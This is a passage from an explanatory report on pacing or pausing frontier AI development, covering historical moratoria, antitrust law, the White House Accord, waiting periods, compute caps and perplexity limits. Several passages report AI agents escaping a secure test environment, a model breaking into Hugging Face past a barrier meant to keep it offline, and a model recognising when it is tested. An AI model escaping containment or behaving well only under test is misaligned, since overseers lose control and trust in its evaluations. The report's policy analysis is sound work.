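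The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a hidden test. Suppose Soviet scientists hid five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty inspections would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one test, while three would have had about a one-in-seven chance. By 1963 President Kennedy was willing to consider six, which would have had a chance of just over one in four. Even that might have deterred a government that feared exposure. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had another reason to refuse. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

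The US declared itself free to resume nuclear testing from the end of 1959, but promised to give notice first. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that weapons research would continue in the meantime. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the US followed within weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium seems to have delayed many tests rather than prevented them.

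The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which the superpowers could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that signed it, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Burr and Montford call it a public health success that also helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive dust. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the superpowers had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to accuse each other in public over possible breaches, which may have helped the treaty survive.

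### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops around 1998 without formally deciding to. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that five member states, the European Commission or both held up every application. Compliance was easy to check because no company could legally sell a new crop without approval.

The EU used the time to write stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain. GMWatch's *Monsanto scientist helped author GM guide* reports that it approved a modified sweetcorn in May 2004. By then the US, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. The WTO ruled in 2006 that a moratorium had existed, although the EU denied it, and that it had caused "undue delays", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. US industry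 groups estimated their lost exports at $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

Approvals to import modified crops resumed, but the industry that might have developed and grown them in Europe largely did not return. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the US in 2012, and Monsanto gave up most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe the next year. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Some voters would count the industry's departure as a success. The halt alone did not cause it, since many Europeans distrusted the crops both before and after the halt. But a company deciding where to build a laboratory in 2001 could not have known when approvals would restart, because nobody had said what would end the halt.

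### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 Berg, David Baltimore and other scientists urged colleagues not to attempt it in patients, citing Asilomar as a precedent. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

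The 2015 appeal for restraint included no means of detecting a breach, and a single team broke it. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, again including Berg, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. They proposed that each country could then allow particular uses if it gave public notice, weighed the case openly and had broad support at home. Governments never adopted this as an international agreement, but many already had national bans. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. China made the practice a crime in 2021.

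The organisers of an international summit said in 2023 that heritable human genome editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In 2025 three professional and industry groups for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year ban, while at least two US start-ups began raising money to develop the technique. National laws have restrained clinics more than scientists' appeals have. Demand has also been low, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead of editing them. It is not yet clear whether the restraint will last once the start-ups' investors want a return.

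### How close these cases are to AI

| Case | Who had to stop | Money at stake | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did those who stopped lose ground for good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Little at first | When scientists published | No |
| Dangerous viruses | 21 funded projects | Mostly public grants | Funders could check their own projects | Some projects never resumed |
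| Nuclear tests | Three governments | Military advantage, not profit | In the air, but often not underground | No |
| Modified crops | A few seed companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Yes | Europe's industry largely did |
| Edited babies | Any capable clinic | Little so far | Only if someone disclosed a birth | No sign of it |
| Frontier AI | A few leading developers | Far more than in the other civilian cases | Large training runs, but not most research | Possibly |

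AI has few leading developers, which makes a halt easier, but the number could grow. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more widely AI chips will spread and the harder they will be to track. The money at stake in AI makes Asilomar a poor guide to whether AI companies would stop voluntarily. It is a better guide to the form that rules could take, with precautions that tighten with the estimated danger and relax as evidence arrives.

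Nuclear testing is the closest match to AI development in how easily governments can detect the activity. A training run that fills a data centre is relatively easy to detect, as atmospheric tests were, while a small team's work on a more efficient training method is harder to detect, as underground tests were. Governments might therefore agree to limit only what they can detect, as they did in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Such a partial limit could still be worthwhile; the treaty, for example, ended most of the fallout from testing. But moving tests underground spared the public most of the harm, whereas training a dangerous model with less computing power would not make it safer.

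The risk of permanently losing a lead by pausing depends on how easily a developer can catch up. Suppose a company with a four-month lead pauses for six months while its rival continues, and ends up two months behind. If it can learn the rival's methods from published papers, it may soon close the gap. But if the rival uses its better models to do research a fifth faster, the gap will grow to about 4.4 months over the following year. Recombinant DNA researchers were in the first situation, because they published their methods and all stopped together. Recursive self-improvement would put AI developers closer to the second.

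Rivals may reject a halt that protects the leader's advantage. In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear materials and activities. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

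### When a pause leaves lasting rules

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research left the most durable institutions. US research bodies still have biosafety committees that descend from the 1976 guidelines, and the virus policy of 2026 encourages institutions to draw on them. The nuclear halt collapsed, but the negotiations it started led to a treaty still in force. The EU kept its labelling and tracing rules. The first virus pause produced a review process that lasted about seven years. The 2019 appeal on embryo editing produced no international body with the power to stop anyone.

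The most durable rules let people continue the work in a safer form. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, and weapons scientists could test underground. Similarly, manufacturers could sell substitutes under the Montreal Protocol. People who can continue their work have less reason to fight a rule or wait for it to lapse. For AI, this would mean using a pause to develop training methods or safeguards that let companies continue with less risk, which is harder than listing forbidden models.

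It also helped when a body with power over the parties adopted the rules. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who ignored its guidelines, but it had no such power over scientists it didn't fund. The virus policy of 2026, half a century later, has the same gap. AI developers depend mostly on private investment, so a government could not rely on threatening to withdraw grants and would need legal authority over them.

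A halt is better judged by whether people resumed the activity with protections they would not otherwise have had, and whether what they gave up was reasonable given what they knew, than by how long it lasted or how serious the danger proved to be. The recombinant DNA moratorium succeeded by this standard, since researchers postponed some experiments for seven months and gained a system for handling much more dangerous ones. The virus pause is harder to judge, because it held up research for three years and led to four reviews. The AI pause requested in the 2023 letter could have failed even if every lab had complied, unless somebody had used the time to write enforceable rules.

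## Can rival AI companies lawfully slow down together?

The biologists who put off gene-splicing experiments in 1974 could publicly agree to do so without much legal risk because they were not selling rival products. AI companies sell competing subscriptions, so customers may have grounds to sue if the companies agree to improve their products more slowly. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause before Amodei's September essay, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

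### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so since 1911 the courts have applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement, signed or not, and that it restrains competition unreasonably.

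Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can respond that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

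Suppose two AI developers would each release a better model in March for fear of coming second, but they agree to wait until September. For six months, their subscribers pay the same price for an older model, so the delay resembles an agreement to cut output. If the developers use the time to fix a fault that leaks subscribers' files, subscribers also benefit, and the agreement is more likely to be lawful under the rule of reason.

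Judges have reason to suspect either version, because the companies may profit from waiting. In the autoplay game, each firm earns 3 more when both abstain, and a judge couldn't tell from that gain alone whether the firms had escaped a harmful race or formed a cartel.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work on buildings and bridges and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that under the Sherman Act, judges may not ask "whether competition is good or bad". Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry that wants an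 exemption has to ask Congress for one.

The case for pacing AI closely resembles the engineers' argument. Its supporters say that rivalry makes developers move too fast and test too little, which means that competition itself is dangerous. If a judge applied the 1978 ruling strictly, the companies could lose even if they proved that claim.

However, the Court accepted in the same ruling that professional rules can be lawful when they promote competition. AI companies could therefore defend a shared test for biological weapons risk more easily than a shared release date, since customers could use the test results to choose between models. The companies might also argue that they are declining to sell something unsafe, whereas the engineers had banned an ordinary part of hiring an engineer. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an agreement to delay a technology that might cause a catastrophe,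 so nobody can be sure whether that argument would succeed.

### Two delays that hurt the public

Carmakers have twice given the authorities good reason to distrust rivals that agree on how fast to develop technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. In 1964, for example, the industry told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers. That approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date.

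The carmakers settled that October in a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing, but they had to stop any joint restraint on pollution controls and license their patents on those controls free of charge. The evidence never went before a jury, so it remains uncertain how much delay the alleged conspiracy caused. But in the California episode, regulators learned what was possible only because some manufacturers stood outside the group.

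In the second case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. Daimler also took part, but it escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. The companies made diesel cars that clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car that uses more fluid can remove more harmful gases, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required.

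In both cases the companies held back protective technology, while an AI slowdown would hold back the source of the danger. The German case therefore applies more closely to agreements on safety work than to a slowdown. If four AI developers agreed to test each model for 30 days and never to advertise longer tests, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake. An agreement that set 30 days as a minimum would leave each developer free to test for longer.

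### The agreement of 12 September and the lawsuit

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had seen the legal problem and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

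Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they ask for an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove. They argue that competition would have improved the chatbots faster, so a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money. Scott Morton and Dinielli applied the same reasoning to free apps that get worse.

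If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less for a year, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one company. These figures are invented, but even a sum several times larger would matter little to companies that investors value at over a trillion dollars. An injunction would matter more, because it could stop the companies from coordinating at all. The Justice Department can also prosecute serious violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years.

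The plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements by named executives, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that they don't accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. The 1978 ruling may make that accusation unnecessary.

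The plaintiffs also treat the discussion of a waiver as evidence of guilt. They argue that the companies showed they understood the legal risk by discussing a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. This seems unfair to a company that asks for permission before acting. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is more damaging. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing how fast to develop.

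The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to anything definite. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive who had said publicly that entering a rival's territory would not be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. The *Buist* plaintiffs have stronger evidence in one respect, because the AI executives were answering a proposal. But an executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to delay a particular model, and a court can't easily measure a slowdown if the companies never agreed on a speed.

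The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI announced a large set of new products on 29 September, 11 days after the plaintiffs sued. *Buist* still appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December 2026.

### The request for an exemption

Congress had considered the problem before the September essay. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on security risks.

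The companies later asked for much more than Amodei's waiver for "safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration compared the request to digging a moat, a business term for a barrier that keeps competitors out.

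An antitrust exemption alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competitors. If the leaders slowed down, companies outside the agreement could catch up, as the independent device makers did in California. The exemption would protect the leaders only if something else held outsiders back, such as a costly licence or a refusal to sell them computing power. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as doubting the companies' sincerity, perhaps for this reason. They were asking for both stricter safety rules, which could burden newcomers, and permission to agree on limits, which could relieve the leaders of having to race.

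Critics outside the government are also suspicious of the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. President Trump has dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". No exemption had become law by early December 2026, and the administration's reply makes one unlikely without pressure from the new Congress.

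### What the companies may do without an exemption

A company can lawfully slow down on its own, even if it hopes rivals will do the same, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. But how it expresses that hope could create legal risk. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war. The FTC objected to the offer itself, whether or not the rival accepted. A promise such as "we will wait three months if you do" could look like a similar offer, yet rivals usually need conditional promises to escape a collective action problem.

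Rivals may also jointly ask the government for rules. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign together for laws that would hurt lorry companies, even if their motive was selfish. Amodei's call for binding federal rules is protected in the same way, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

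Antitrust law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy, but not those who jointly withhold their services to get it. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, although many people thought the fees were far too low. By that reasoning, AI companies could sign a joint letter asking Congress for a waiting period, but could not agree to stop training until Congress passed one.

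Joint safety standards are lawful if the process for setting them is fair, but companies that manipulate the process can be held liable. In 1980, steel producers packed the annual meeting of a fire safety association with 230 people to vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won the vote by 394 to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued one of the steel producers, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the court tripled. In AI, a standard that required equipment only the largest developers own could lead to a similar lawsuit.

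US law reduces the antitrust risk of some joint research. Courts must judge a research venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture face only actual damages, rather than triple, if they later lose a case. In the subscription example, that would cut the damages from $360 million to $120 million. These protections suit a joint project on monitoring AI agents, but an agreement to do less research would be much harder to fit under them.

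Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives the companies more room to cooperate than talk of a waiver suggests. Many specialists seem to agree. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for safety cooperation but saw value in official guidance. One expert wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. Another warned that accepting safety as an excuse for reduced competition would invite companies to offer many other excuses. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes the experts anonymously, so their answers are a sample of opinion, not a settled legal view.

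The Justice Department can give guidance in a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge its plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure executives who fear prosecution, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. An agency can also change its position. One of the Chamber's experts saw that as an advantage, because officials can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.

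The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under it, the president can authorise voluntary agreements between companies to deal with a threat to national defence, and a company that keeps to the approved terms has a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. An AI slowdown might qualify, but the administration would have to sponsor it, and it has called the companies' request an attempt to shut out competitors.

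American permission would not be enough for companies that also sell in Europe. EU law forbids agreements that restrict technical development, and US agencies can't waive it. But when the Commission fined the German carmakers, it also told them which joint work was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and shared software for dosing the fluid. AI companies could ask the Commission for a similar list.

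### The White House Accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement over an exemption. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

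1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while presidential adviser David Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The text says laws may eventually make sense. None of the four layers limits the pace of development, so a company could meet every term and still race its rivals.

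Signing the accord required little change from the companies. Several of the practices were already in place, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and they had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the internet. The outside auditor and the board committee could improve on these practices if the companies give them real access and publish their findings.

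The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's approval does not protect those meetings from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from federal officials would not have excused them. The companies would be wise not to discuss release dates or training schedules at the meetings.

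### What single companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further on their own. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said in late September that its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. Anthropic acted later in the autumn. The table compares the voluntary measures that were public by early December 2026. The cost estimates for Anthropic are illustrative because neither company has published a figure.

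| Measure | Likely cost to the company | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Small | OpenAI promised the same within two days |
| The Accord's four layers | Small where controls already existed | All six companies signed at once |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Unknown | No matching pause known |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research | 1.4 days of progress if the model speeds research by 10 percent, 14 if it doubles the speed | No matching wait known |
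| Anthropic's delay of its next main training run by at least six weeks | Half of a three-month lead | No matching delay known |

The measures that demand little of companies spread quickly, but the more demanding ones have not, as the earlier recruitment example would predict. Anthropic's delay is recent, so rivals may still respond to it.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. After its agents escaped, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. It also launched products that month despite the pauses. Basu reports that Altman would delay the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but also that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's training delay is a better test of restraint because the company chose it before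 any accident forced it to stop.

*Buist* may make other companies less likely to copy such steps. A rival that copies Anthropic's delay for its own reasons acts lawfully, but the plaintiffs could cite its delay as proof that the September agreement was real. A cautious lawyer might advise the rival to go ahead as planned, or to delay without saying why, and other companies can't be encouraged by a delay they don't know about.

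### The ruling or law that would settle it

A first ruling in *Buist* may not decide whether a definite agreement to slow down would be lawful, because the case could end with the judge finding that the executives' statements were too vague to form an agreement. A case about an agreement with clear terms, such as a shared 60-day wait before using new models, would be more useful. The court would then have to decide whether the 1978 decision rules out safety as a defence when the product could harm millions of people who never bought it. Only the Supreme Court could settle that for the whole country, which would probably take years.

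Congress could settle the question sooner. It could exempt agreements from antitrust law if a regulator has approved them. The agreements could cover safety and the pace of development but not prices or customers, smaller developers would be free to stay out, and the exemption would end on a set date. Or Congress could set the pace itself, for example by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier developer. The companies would then need no agreement, just as the cigarette companies needed none once Congress had banned their commercials. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to the second approach.

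## Would an AI slowdown hold across borders, and how much time would it buy?

A US law could bind every American AI developer, but not a Chinese one. If China kept going, the US could slow down only until it had used up its lead. It would gain even less time if American developers found ways around the law, and some kinds of limits are much easier to evade than others.

### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer that finishes a new model must wait a set time before using it for AI research. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would require such a wait. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), a developer could test the model, sell it and use it for safety work during the wait, but could not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to improve training methods. Any change to the model's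 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would restart the wait. The bill does not yet set its length.

The bill's wait would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are improving so fast that a new model just under this limit could beat larger models several months old. A developer could then do its research with the smaller model and lose little. It could also let a start-up do research with the new model and benefit from the results. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might release a large improvement in several small steps.

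### Caps on research computing

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. Under their proposal, the research share might fall to about 20 percent and the customer share rise to 51 percent.

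A cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for research does not stop its total computing power from growing. Suppose a company cuts that share from 64 to 15 percent while its total grows by 180 percent a year, the rate ronbodkin assumes in *AI Takeoff* (2026). After about 17 months, its researchers would have as much computing power as before the cut.

The simplest way to evade a cap is to call capability research something else. For example, a project to make AI agents more reliable could count as safety work and still produce a more capable product. Dean and Larsen would treat any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow. A broad definition makes relabelling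 harder, but it could discourage safety research that has commercial uses.

AI developers may be able to make AI safer without slowing capability research, by taking computing power for safety research from customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. In the main example, taking computing power early from customers cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows.

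### Proof of safety

Amodei would also let the government block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This ties the delay to the danger, because a developer with good evidence of safety would not have to wait. But a developer could pass by making its model look safer than it is, for example by choosing favourable tests.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed signs in 9.6 percent of runs that it knew it was being tested, up from 2.8 percent for an earlier model. Such awareness makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything.

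Lifland expects disputes over which models to block and prefers caps on research computing. But Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

### Limits set by perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its average error is called loss, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, or a perplexity of about 2.7. This means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

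In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies most advances in AI, so perplexity is a useful measure for comparing developers. Under this proposal, each developer would promise not to pass a certain perplexity level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI has published its own record, although this helps competitors see where it stands.

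Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss could even stop a weaker model before a stronger one. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

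Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. The third is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

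In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best ones. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is not certain of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

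Developers would also have little time to agree on the levels. The evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's record, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, loss would reach a limit 0.08 below the current level in about six months, rather than the more than three and a half years it would have taken before.

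### How long the limits would delay AI

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long a slowdown would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work. Its estimates come from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development.

| Limit | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
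| Anthropic's 14-day wait | It stays in force as progress speeds up | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for office work |
| Six-week delay of one training run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on research computing | It starts in January 2027 | About a year for very rapid self-improvement |

How much a wait slows research depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose new models double the speed of research every 120 days. Researchers who must use 60-day-old models would then work at about 71 percent of the speed the newest ones would allow. If the speed doubled every 60 days, they would work at half speed. They would also finish each new model later, which delays the one after it. This helps explain why the second milestone slips further than the first, and why Gould and Bostock, using the same computer model, find that a 60-day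 wait delays superintelligence by 126 days.

Anthropic's six-week training delay gains little time because it postpones one step, once, while the company's other research continues. The training run can then use what researchers learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but still expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it.

A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a deployment lag matters more once AI does most of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore favours combining the two. Larsen and Dean (2026) think even the year gained from a 15 percent cap would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would have to use that year to agree on something more lasting.

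All these estimates are uncertain. The waits are medians from wide ranges, and it is generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every improvement. The inputs are also hard to measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029, but by December his median forecast was May 2027.

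In a similar model, Ronbodkin changed the assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether research results will hold up in real use. If AI learns this slowly, the office-work milestone arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. The estimated delays would probably be shorter if AI improved more slowly, because older models would then be less of a handicap, but this doesn't mean the estimates are off by 20 months.

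### Does China have to agree?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety research needs. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He mentions international agreement only briefly, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough.

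Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US would have to persuade China to slow down too. If a year or two of research were enough, as Amodei hopes, the US might be able to get almost that much time without a treaty.

In remarks quoted by Iyer, Amodei says that under his plan "mostly it's each side slowing itself down", while the US blocks theft and shipments of materials to China. He sees a strong chance that this would gain an extra year or two. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China's AI development. The plan therefore depends partly on China choosing to slow down, or on the US being able to slow it.

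A US slowdown might also slow China, even without an agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Suppose the US is eight months ahead and a slowdown delays it by twelve. If China's progress is independent of America's, China ends up four months ahead. If losing access to better American models slows China by six months, the US still leads by two.

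How long the US could slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is compatible with Lifland's view that the lead is much shorter than the time safety research needs.

For example, an eight-month lead over China would outlast a 60- to 90-day wait, which might delay progress by 2 to 5 months. A 15 percent cap on research computing might delay progress by a year, which would erase the lead unless the slowdown also held China back.

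### What the two governments have said

In December a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's remark that he would support a truly global pause if governments could verify it. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), the ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI under control. It neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Amodei thinks that a pause is very unlikely but that governments should try for one. President Trump has rejected a pause because he thinks it would give China an advantage.

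The two governments have at least begun to cooperate. During a Chinese state visit to the US in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the move in his November essay.

A hotline could help in an emergency, such as one country's AI model breaking into another's systems, but it does not limit anyone's research. Negotiating such limits would be much harder. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

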